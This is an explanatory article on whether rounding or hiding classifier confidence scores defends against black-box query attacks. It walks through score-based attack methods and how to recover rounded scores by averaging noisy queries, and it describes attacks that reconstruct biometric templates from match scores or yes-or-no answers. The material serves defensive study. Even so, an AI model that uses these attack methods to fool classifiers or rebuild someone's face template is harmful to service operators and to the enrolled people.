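# Hiding or coarsening classifier confidence scores as a defence against query attacks

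## What a classifier returns and what an attacker can ask

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers also give each class a confidence score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. Many companies offer classification as an online service. A customer submits an input, which counts as one query, and gets an answer back without seeing the model that produced it.

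An attacker can use the same service to look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. By sending many slightly different inputs and watching how the scores move, the attacker can find a small change that produces a wrong answer. Operators can respond by returning a rounded score, a band such as "high confidence", or only a label. This takes very little effort and doesn't change the model, but it also takes information away from every legitimate user, and some of them need the score to decide what to do.

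### From logits to a label

Take a photograph of a stop sign and a neural network with three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. The network's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the logits are 3.2 for stop, 2.1 for yield and 0.4 for speed limit. The softmax function converts logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

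The exponentials of the three logits are 24.53, 8.17 and 1.49, and they sum to 34.19. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.7175 for stop, 0.2388 for yield and 0.0436 for speed limit. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is stop, and the classifier's confidence in that label is 0.7175.

How close the label is to changing depends on the runner-up as well. The margin is the score of the current class $y$ minus the score of its strongest rival:

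$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for input $x$. The stop sign's margin is 0.479 in probabilities and 1.1 in logits. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so both margins reach zero at the same point, and below zero the label is no longer stop. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write the attacker's objective as minimizing this margin for an image that the classifier gets right.

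A score of 0.7175 looks like a claim about how often such answers are right. Calibration is the property that makes the claim true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin:

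$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose 100 test photographs fall into two bins. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, but the classifier gets 51 of them right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.70, and it gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

Most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, using 15 bins. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, reached 16.53% because its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$ that the developer fits on held-out data, reduced that to 1.26%. With $T = 2$, the stop sign's probabilities become 0.548, 0.316 and 0.135. The confidence drops, but the label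 is still stop because dividing by a positive constant cannot reorder the classes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares model families with and without temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. Dashtbani and colleagues measured an ECE of only 2.68% for an unmodified 18-layer network on the ten-class version of the CIFAR benchmark, but they used 100 bins, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

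All of these are averages over ordinary test inputs, so they guarantee nothing about an input built to fool the classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes networks giving wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. A score of 0.99 that would be good evidence about a typical photograph may be worthless for an adversarial one, even if the classifier is well calibrated.

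### The same prediction in five forms

An operator can report the classifier's result for the stop sign in more or less detail. In the table below, the band "medium" covers confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. The last column shows the output after a very slight change to the photograph lowers the logit for stop from 3.20 to 3.19 and raises the logit for yield from 2.10 to 2.11.

| Form of output | Original photograph | Slightly altered photograph |
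|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | stop 0.7175, yield 0.2388, speed limit 0.0436 | stop 0.7138, yield 0.2424, speed limit 0.0438 |
| Top k (here k = 1) | stop 0.7175 | stop 0.7138 |
| Rounded to one decimal | stop 0.7, yield 0.2, speed limit 0.0 | stop 0.7, yield 0.2, speed limit 0.0 |
| Confidence band | stop, medium | stop, medium |
| Label only | stop | stop |

The person who altered the photograph can tell from the first two forms that the change helped, but learns nothing from the other three on this query. Rounding to two decimals would have revealed the change, since 0.7175 rounds to 0.72 and 0.7138 to 0.71.

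The order in the table is approximate, because an exact top score gives more information about the leading class than a rounded list does, but none about the other classes. Some services' outputs fall between those in the table. Some return a ranked list of labels without scores, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) count as label-only in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, giving Google Photos as an example. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, returned scores for a handful of top classes when they studied it, and those scores did not sum to one.

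Top-k output is probably the most common form in practice. One reason, according to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, is that a service with tens of thousands of possible labels saves network traffic by sending only the likely ones, and few customers would want the rest. The survey sorts services by whether they return every score, the top k or only a label. It has no separate category for rounded scores or bands.

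### What the attacker may change, and how often they may ask

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The limit is essential to the definition, since without one the attacker could simply swap the stop sign for a picture of a yield sign. Ilyas and colleagues state the task as follows: given an input $x$, a target class $y_{adv}$ and a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, find an input $x_{adv}$ that the classifier labels $y_{adv}$ and for which

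$$\| x_{adv} - x \|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice is $\epsilon = 0.05$, which lets each value change by about 12 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Other attacks limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are much easier, so the success rates of the two are not directly comparable.

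The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before stopping or being stopped. Money, rate limits and the risk of raising suspicion can all limit it. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai's detector of explicit images, which charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Experiments usually set a fixed budget; Dashtbani and colleagues allow 10,000 queries. Some attackers face no limit, for instance when the model runs on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters but answers every query.

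Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker sees everything, including the model's parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that the main reason to study this attacker is to test a system against the worst case. Hiding or coarsening the scores doesn't stop this attacker, who can compute them from the parameters.

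Black-box attackers cannot see the model's parameters. In a score-based attack, they use the confidence scores or logits that the service returns to estimate which changes to the input shrink the margin. In a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), they see only the predicted class. They usually start with an input the classifier already gets wrong, often a heavily distorted one, and move it step by step towards the original input while checking that the label stays wrong.

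A transfer attack needs no answers from the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples against a fully inspectable substitute model, then tries them on the target. This often works because models trained by different people for the same task tend to make overlapping mistakes, although Ilyas and colleagues caution that targeted attacks transfer less dependably. Attackers can also combine transfer with score-based attacks. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four substitute models and full scores from the target. The attacker first tried examples from the substitutes, then ran a score-based attack only on the images that had failed to transfer. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, and every attack still succeeded.

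### One output for two readers

An operator who cannot tell users from attackers has to give both the same output. A confidence score can be useful to users. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that sent human analysts the pages it marked as uncertain, which would have been impossible without some measure of uncertainty.

Hiding a classifier's confidence scores makes its errors harder to find but does not remove them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a classifier that switches from reporting probabilities to reporting only the most likely class. After the switch, a tiny change to an image usually leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. The classifier still misclassifies the same images as before, and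 the attacker can look for them with a substitute model instead.

Similar defences have failed before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change an input. It reports that defences relying on this effect can be circumvented. That verdict is too harsh for hidden scores, because those defences claimed to withstand white-box attackers, while an operator who withholds scores can make the more modest claim that errors are now harder to find.

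Hiding scores can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a standard image classifier with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all probabilities visible, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. At Clarifai's quoted rate, the attack would cost roughly 22 dollars with all probabilities visible and roughly 6,500 dollars with the label alone. Even so, 90% of the label-only attacks succeeded, on a smaller sample of 100 images.

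Attacks now need fewer queries than they did then, but label-only attacks still need many more than score-based ones. Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at about 20% success within 10,000 queries, whereas attacks with full scores succeed almost every time. Dashtbani and colleagues describe strong score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and label-only attacks as needing thousands. This difference matters only against attackers who search by querying the classifier. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run any optimisation, so hiding the scores would probably have made little difference to them.

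It is harder to judge how much outputs between full scores and bare labels hinder an attacker. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for top-k output. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to a service that reveals only the top score, it mostly did worse than a label-only attack. Showing the top score still cannot be safer than hiding it, since an attacker can ignore it. The weak results probably reflect how few people have worked on attacks for this setting, so an operator who takes comfort from them is relying on that lack of research.

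## How score-based attacks use confidence

A score-based attacker can use the returned scores to estimate the gradient of the margin, which is how fast the margin changes as each pixel value increases, and then shift every pixel value in the direction that lowers the margin. Or the attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) sorts the score-based attacks since 2017 into these two families, gradient estimation and random search.

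### Estimating the gradient

The attacker queries the image $x$, then queries it again after adding a small random change $\mu u$. The direction $u$ holds one random number for each pixel value, and $\mu$ is the step size. The difference between the two margins, divided by $\mu$, approximates the slope of the margin in that direction. A single slope reveals little about any one pixel, so the attacker repeats the measurement for $m$ random directions, multiplies each slope by its direction and averages the results:

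$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu} \, u_i$$

Here $f$ is the margin and $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimator as widely used, with the random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every slope mixes the effects of all the pixels, but in the average for any one pixel, the effects of the others are as likely to be positive as negative, so they tend to cancel.

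An invented example with two pixel values shows the cancellation. Suppose the stop sign's margin is 0.479, the step size is 0.01, and the random numbers are all 1 or −1. The attacker first raises both values by 0.01 and the margin becomes 0.489, so the slope is 1. Multiplying the slope by the direction (1, 1) gives (1, 1). The attacker then raises the first value and lowers the second, and the margin becomes 0.509, so the slope is 3. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (3, −3). The average of the two results is (2, −1), so the margin rises with the first pixel value and falls with the second. Lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 should reduce the margin to 0.449.

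A real attack repeats this with a fresh estimate after every move:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon \bigl( x_t - \eta \, \text{sign}(\hat{g}(x_t)) \bigr)$$

The attacker moves each pixel value by a fixed amount $\eta$ against the sign of its estimated gradient, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any value that has passed the perturbation limit.

The first attack of this kind on a large image classifier needed far more queries. In *ZOO*, short for zeroth order optimization, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time. They raised the value by 0.0001, lowered it by 0.0001 and divided the difference between the two results by 0.0002. Their largest target was Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input has 268,203 pixel values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. To use fewer queries per step, they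 updated only 128 values at a time. They also began with a coarse 32 × 32 pattern that they enlarged to full size, and later concentrated on the regions where the pattern had changed most. Even with such techniques, attacks on ImageNet classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries, according to *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018).

*ZOO* also introduced a method that compares the logarithms of the returned probabilities. Chen and colleagues used logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and small changes to the image then barely move the scores. For softmax outputs, the difference between two logarithms equals the difference between the two logits. The logarithms of the stop sign's probabilities, 0.7175 and 0.2388, differ by 1.10, which is its logit margin. A service that returns precise probabilities therefore reveals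 how far apart the logits are.

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues replaced the single-pixel measurements with random directions across the whole image, a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). They queried the classifier twice for each direction, once with the change added to the image and once with it subtracted, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Their attacks were targeted, so they followed the probability of the target class. With all probabilities visible, 99.2% of their attacks on Inception v3 succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating one full gradient pixel by pixel would take about fifty times as many.

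Score-based attacks need so few queries because a poor estimate of the gradient can be enough. *Prior Convictions* reports an experiment in which the attacker knew the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of pixel values and guessed the rest. A single step with a perturbation limit of 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. About half of the guesses would have been right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with about 50% if the attacker had guessed them all.

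The same paper proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the gradient. But attackers do know that the gradient changes little from one step to the next, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. They also know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The bandit attack, named after a family of methods for learning from limited feedback, uses both facts by carrying its gradient estimate over from step to step and treating tiles of pixels as units. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, the failure rate fell from 22.2% with NES to 4.6% with the bandit attack, and the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,117. These averages understate the gain because they cover only successful attacks, and the bandit attack also succeeded on harder images. On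 the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed an average of 703 queries.

### Keeping only the changes that lower the margin

Random search doesn't need a slope. The attacker proposes a changed image $x_q$, compares its margin with that of the best image so far, $x_k$, and keeps whichever is lower:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if } f(x_q) < f(x_k) \\ x_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

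The table below follows seven queries on the stop sign, with invented margins.

| Query | Margin | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original image) | 0.479 | Starts here |
| 2 | 0.452 | Keeps the change |
| 3 | 0.467 | Discards it and returns to the image from query 2 |
| 4 | 0.310 | Keeps the change |
| 5 | 0.318 | Discards it and returns to the image from query 4 |
| 6 | 0.094 | Keeps the change |
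| 7 | −0.021 | Stops, because the label is now "yield" |

The third image is better than the original, but the attacker discards it because the second is better still. The attacker uses only whether the confidence dropped, not by how much.

The number of queries this takes depends mostly on which changes the attacker proposes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing their colour values by the maximum allowed. At each later query, it picks a square at a random position and sets each of the square's colour channels to the upper or lower limit. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and a fixed schedule shrinks them to about 3 pixels by the end of a 10,000-query attack.

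On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, against 401 when the researchers changed the same number of scattered pixels independently. They argue that squares work well because networks of this kind process images through small square filters, and a square patch completely fills more of those filters than any other shape of the same area.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All the attacks were untargeted, with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks. These are historical results on undefended networks. SignHunter, an attack from 2020, tries to find only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value.

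| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 queries | 1.4%, 727 queries | 2.0%, 394 queries |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 queries | 0.1%, 129 queries | 0.3%, 95 queries |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 queries | 0.0%, 73 queries | 0.0%, 31 queries |

Square Attack's median query count was much lower than its average, at 24 on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. On VGG-16, the initial stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before the attacker had compared any scores, so hiding the scores would not have protected those images.

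### What an attacker can do with 100 or 1,000 queries

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that existing score-based attacks can halve a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries, with perturbations limited to 8/255 (about 0.03). Their measurements support this for only some attacks. The undefended network classified 94.78% of the test images correctly, so halving its accuracy means reducing it to 47.39%.

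| Attack (untargeted) | Accuracy after 100 queries | Accuracy after 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| SignHunter | 41.14% | 0.04% |
| SimBA | 53.04% | 3.95% |
| Bandits | 69.86% | 41.03% |
| NES | 83.42% | 12.24% |

Square Attack and SignHunter pass the test. SimBA, a random search that makes small changes in a fixed set of directions, comes close. The two gradient-estimation attacks fall well short because they use a batch of queries for every gradient estimate and can't take many steps with only 100. The study also includes QueryNet, which uses the target's scores and trains substitute models on its answers. It cut accuracy to 13.50% within 100 queries.

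The claim also depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues aimed Square Attack at one particular wrong label, accuracy after 100 queries was still 75.59%. On ImageNet, with a tighter perturbation limit of 4/255, the untargeted attack reduced one network's accuracy from 77.11% to 52.27% after 100 queries and to 9.25% after 2,500. A cap of 100 queries per image would therefore have given that network some protection, but a cap of 2,500 would have given it very little.

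After 2,500 queries, the bandit attack did worse than NES, although *Prior Convictions* had found it clearly better on ImageNet. The attacks' settings may explain the reversal, so a defender shouldn't rely on the exact ranking of the gradient methods.

More recent tests show that the older attacks still work. Javeri and colleagues gave attackers 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 0.05. On an undefended 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of images with an average of 112 queries, SignHunter on 98.97% with 230, and Bandits on 98.03% with 186. On ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of ImageNet photographs and Bandits on 87.05%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network that doesn't rely on the same small filters, Square Attack's success rate was only slightly lower, at 97.90%, but Bandits' fell to 76.46%.

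Square Attack needed an average of 134 queries on ResNet-50 in this test, nearly twice the 73 that its inventors reported at the same perturbation limit. The two teams may have used differently trained copies of the network or different attack settings. Either way, a published average is only a rough estimate of how many queries an attack on an operator's own model would need.

The attacks in the 2026 test date from 2018 to 2024. The newest, BruSLe, changes only a few pixels and succeeded on 79.78% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its rate is not comparable with the others because its limit is on the number of pixels it may change. Javeri and colleagues also cite a score-based attack from 2025 that they did not test. Their figures are best read as a minimum for what a well-informed attacker could achieve now.

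### What each method needs from the scores

To estimate a gradient, the attacker must be able to see small differences in score. In the two-pixel example, the margin rose twice as fast as the first pixel value. With the step that *ZOO* uses, the two margins measured for that pixel would differ by only 0.0004. Rounding to two decimals would usually hide that difference, making the estimated slope zero.

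The attacker can take a larger step to make the difference in scores visible again. *Prior Convictions* describes a trade-off in which a smaller step follows the true slope more closely but is more affected by limited precision and noise. The attacker can accept some loss of accuracy because a rough gradient is enough for a successful attack. Coarser scores are therefore more likely to hinder gradient estimation than to prevent it.

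A random search attack only needs to see whether a change raises or lowers the margin. If the operator divided all logits by ten, every logit margin would shrink to a tenth of its size, but their order would stay the same, so an attacker comparing logit margins would keep and discard the same changes. To disrupt this comparison, the operator would have to hide or falsify the order itself, as defences that return altered scores aim to do.

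An experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues partly supports this distinction. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, which discourages large logits. With changes to each pixel limited to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and up to 20,000 queries, Square Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.6%, while the bandit attack reduced it only to 37.3%. But SignHunter, which also ignores the size of the gradient, left accuracy at 65.7%, so needing only signs can't fully explain Square Attack's greater success.

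The size of the proposed changes probably matters too. Square Attack's first squares on a 224 × 224 image cover 7,500 colour values and can change each by as much as 0.1, whereas *ZOO* changes one value by 0.0001. A larger change to the image is more likely to change the margin enough to show up in coarsened scores. This advantage should shrink as the squares get smaller.

Coarse scores also make ties common, and published accept rules differ in how they handle them. Under the rule given above, the attacker discards a change that leaves the margin the same, but in the version that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the attacker keeps it. This hardly matters with precise scores, because exact ties are rare. With coarse scores, an attacker who discards ties stays at the same image until a change produces a visible drop, while one who keeps them moves among images with the same reported margin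 and may reach one closer to the next drop.

An untargeted attacker needs only the top two scores to calculate the margin, so returning the top five probabilities instead of all 1,000 still gives this attacker enough information. A targeted attacker needs the score of one particular class, which a short list may leave out. If the classifier returns only a label, neither method, in the forms described here, can measure progress until the label changes.

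## Rounding scores and reporting confidence bands

Rounding replaces a score $s$ with the nearest multiple of a step $D$:

$$Q_D(s) = D \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{s}{D}\right)$$

Rounding to two decimals reports scores in steps of 0.01, and rounding to one decimal reports them in steps of 0.1. The reported score changes only when the true score crosses a rounding edge, which lies halfway between two neighbouring rounded values. Two-decimal rounding has edges at 0.995, 0.985 and 0.975, for example. Confidence bands are a coarser form of rounding in which the operator chooses the edges and names each range. A service that reports "high" from 0.9 upwards, "medium" from 0.5 to 0.9 and "low" below 0.5 has edges at 0.9 and 0.5.

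Rounding can hide a small change in a score but never reverses it, so if the reported score for a class has fallen, the true score has fallen too. The margin between two scores is less reliable, because the attacker subtracts one rounded score from another, and each can be wrong by up to half a rounding step. Suppose the top two scores are 0.56 and 0.34, and a change to the image makes them 0.54 and 0.26. The true margin has risen from 0.22 to 0.28. With scores rounded to one decimal place, the reported margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so a random search would keep a change that it should discard.

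### Why small probes read zero

To estimate a gradient, the attacker changes the image slightly and compares the scores before and after. Suppose a change with a step size of 0.001 lowers the top score from 0.9973 to 0.9969. The true slope is −0.0004 / 0.001 = −0.4. If the classifier rounds scores to two decimals, it reports both as 1.00 and the attacker measures a slope of zero. An equal fall from 0.9952 to 0.9948 would cross the rounding threshold at 0.995, so the reported score would drop from 1.00 to 0.99. The attacker would then measure a slope of −10, which is 25 times too steep.

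These errors cancel on average if the score is equally likely to start anywhere within a rounding step. With a step of 0.01, a fall of 0.0004 crosses the edge of a step in 4% of cases and is reported as a fall of 0.01 each time, so the average reported fall is also 0.0004. But an attacker working on one image has only one starting score, and unless it is close to an edge, small probes don't change the reported score.

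Probes often change scores by much less than the rounding step. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured how far random probes moved the probability of a target class. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a step size of 0.001, the average change was 0.0002 and the median only 0.00000003. On Inception v3, with a step size of 0.00001, the average was 0.00000005. Even two-decimal rounding has a step of 0.01, which is 50 times the CIFAR-10 average and 200,000 times the Inception v3 average.

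Very confident predictions start on a flat region of the rounded score, because softmax squeezes a wide range of logits into the last few thousandths below 1. With two classes, a top score of 0.9973 corresponds to a logit margin of 5.91. The margin must fall to 5.29 before the score reaches 0.995 and the two-decimal output changes. From a score of 0.9999, the margin would have to fall by 3.92. Around 0.7, a fall of about 0.05 in the margin crosses a whole rounding step.

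The table shows how far the attacker must get, starting from 0.9973 with two classes, before the output changes for the first time.

| Output | Score at the first visible change | Logit margin at that score | Share of the way to a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 0.995 | 5.29 | 10% |
| One decimal | 0.95 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Bands with an edge at 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 63% |
| Label only | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

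How many images start on the flat region depends on the model. Aithal and Li also give the average probability of the classes that did not come first, which implies an average top score of about 0.99 for their CIFAR-10 network but only about 0.7 for Inception v3. Two-decimal rounding should therefore delay the start of an attack more on the CIFAR-10 network. Calibration can reduce this delay. If temperature scaling with $T = 2$ lowers the score of 0.9973 to 0.9505, the next rounding edge is at 0.945, and the original logit margin needs to fall by only 0.22 instead of 0.62 to change the rounded score.

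### Larger probes and averaged answers

An attacker who keeps measuring zero change in the score can try a larger probe. If the logit margin in the example keeps falling at the same rate, a probe 4.5 times as large will change the two-decimal score, and one 27 times as large will reach the band edge at 0.9. However, larger probes give less accurate estimates of the slope.

*Output Randomization* (2021) tested the effect of a larger probe step on *ZOO*, an attack that probes one pixel value at a time, using a classifier of handwritten digits. The larger step slightly raised the attack's success rate when the operator added random noise to the scores, but greatly reduced it on the undefended classifier. The experiment didn't include rounding, but it suggests that enlarging the probe until the score changes can make an attack less successful, at least with *ZOO*.

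Alternatively, the attacker can query many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and average the scores. The noise is necessary because an identical image would get the same rounded score every time. It pushes the true score over the nearest rounding threshold in some copies, and the share that cross shows roughly how close the original score is to that threshold. If 70 out of 100 copies return 0.99 and 30 return 1.00, the average is 0.993, which includes a third decimal place that the service never reported.

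The number of queries this takes follows from the size of the rounding step. Suppose the reported score is always one of two neighbouring levels, $a$ or $a + D$, and a share $q$ of the copies return the higher one. The variance of a single answer is

$$\text{Var} = D^2 q (1 - q) \le \frac{D^2}{4}$$

It is largest when $q$ is one half, so the standard deviation is at most $D/2$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who wants a standard error of $e$ therefore needs at most

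$$n = \left( \frac{D}{2e} \right)^2$$

queries. For $e = 0.001$, that is 25 queries with two decimals and 2,500 with one. Making the step ten times as coarse makes the average up to a hundred times as expensive.

Estimating a gradient requires the difference between two scores, and both averages contribute to its error. To measure the difference with the same standard error, the attacker needs up to $(D/e)^2$ queries in total, or 100 for scores rounded to two decimals and 10,000 for scores rounded to one. Many experiments allow 10,000 queries for a whole attack, so measuring a single slope this way could use them all if scores are rounded to one decimal.

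An attacker can use far fewer queries by adding the same noise patterns to both images. The reported scores for a pair then differ only when a rounding boundary lies between the two true scores. Suppose the noise spreads the true score evenly over one rounding step $D$ and the probe shifts every copy's score by $\Delta$. A share $\Delta / D$ of the pairs will differ, each by $D$, so the variance per pair is slightly less than $D\Delta$ instead of up to $D^2/2$. For a true change of 0.001 and scores rounded to one decimal place, about 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.001, which reduces the number of queries from 10,000 to about 200. The real reduction would be smaller, since a probe does not shift every noisy copy's score equally.

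In either case, the attacker recovers a smoothed score, the average over noisy versions of the image. This may differ from the score of the image itself, and more queries do not remove the difference. But gradient attacks can often work with a smoothed score. Javeri and colleagues note that the usual estimator with random directions already measures the gradient of a smoothed function. An attacker using it can increase the step size and the number of directions without a separate averaging stage.

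Averaging also fails if the noise never reaches an edge. If all 2,500 copies return 1.00, the attacker learns almost nothing about the slope. Stronger noise may reach an edge, and the perturbation limit allows it because the limit applies only to the finished adversarial example. But stronger noise also makes the smoothed score a poorer guide to the original image. Ilyas and colleagues applied the same idea to a service that returned only labels, using the share of noisy copies classified as the target class in place of the missing score.

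### Rounded match scores in face recognition

Biometric researchers tried rounding against a similar attack more than twenty years ago. A face-recognition system converts an enrolled person's photograph into a compact description, the template. It compares later photographs with the template and gives each a match score, which is higher when the two are more alike. An attacker can start with any face, make small changes and keep those that raise the score until the image resembles the enrolled person. This attack, called hill-climbing, works like the random search described above except that the score goes up. Adler (2003) pointed out that encrypting the template does not help if the attacker can still obtain match scores.

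The BioAPI Consortium, which published a standard programming interface for biometric software, recommended in 2001 that systems return only quantized scores, which are rounded to a fixed set of levels. Small changes to the image would then usually leave the score unchanged. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by keeping the score next to a boundary between two levels.

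His attack builds the face from eigenfaces, which are patterns of variation computed from a database of other people's photographs. At each step, it picks an eigenface and one quarter of the image at random. It then adds random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter, searching for the smallest amount that lowers the reported score by one level. The true score is now just below the boundary between two levels, so even a slight improvement raises the reported score. The attack tries 15 amounts of the eigenface in the chosen quarter, keeps the best one, removes the noise and starts again.

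Adler tested this on a commercial face-recognition program with five randomly chosen targets and rounding steps of 0.001 (effectively no rounding), 0.5 and 1.0. He expressed success as the probability that two images with a given match score show the same person. For a representative target, this probability began at 0.229. After 3,000 rounds, it was 0.998 with a step of 0.001, 0.997 with a step of 0.5 and 0.978 with a step of 1.0. It exceeded 0.95 for every target even with the coarsest step.

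A run took 135,000 comparisons, which would cost about $320 at Clarifai's quoted rate. Adler concluded that rounding does not prevent the reconstruction of faces, but his results are a little more favourable to rounding than this conclusion suggests. With a step of 1.0, the finished image would not have fooled a system set to accept 1% of impostors. He expected more rounds and more eigenfaces to improve the attack, but did not test this. He also noted that such a coarse step, worth up to 10.6 percentage points of confidence, removes a lot of information the application might need.

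An attacker could try the same method on an image classifier. They would add noise to one part of the stop sign until the reported score was about to drop from 1.00 to 0.99, then look for changes elsewhere that made it drop. This would be more efficient than relying on random noise to bring the score to a rounding edge, since the attacker chooses where to measure. The method assumes that a change has much the same effect with and without the noise. Adler kept the noise and the change in opposite quarters of the face, but a modern network may combine distant parts of an image in ways that let the noise alter the change's effect.

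In *Reversing the Irreversible*, a survey of reconstruction attacks, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024) report that other researchers have used match scores to reconstruct irises and hand shapes. Some newer systems that compare encrypted templates return only whether the person matches, without a score. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, show that an attacker can recover the template from these yes-or-no answers too.

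Their attack treats a template as a point described by $d$ numbers. The system accepts any other point within a fixed distance $T$, so the accepted points fill a sphere with the template at its centre. The attacker first submits templates from other faces until one passes. From that point they go a distance of $2T$ in a random direction, which takes them outside the sphere, and repeatedly halve the interval between an accepted and a rejected point. After $P$ halvings, they know a point on the surface to within $T/2^P$. Finding $d + 1$ such points gives enough equations to calculate the centre. If a random face passes with probability FMR, the false match rate, the expected number of attempts is

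$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}} + P(d + 1)$$

For a template of 512 numbers, a false match rate of 0.1% and 20 halvings, this comes to 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. With exact squared distances instead of yes-or-no answers, the attacker would need 513. Hiding the score therefore requires about 22 times as many attempts in this example, but the recovered template is just as precise for practical purposes. Rahimi and colleagues turned recovered templates into face images that passed the system more than 98% of the time.

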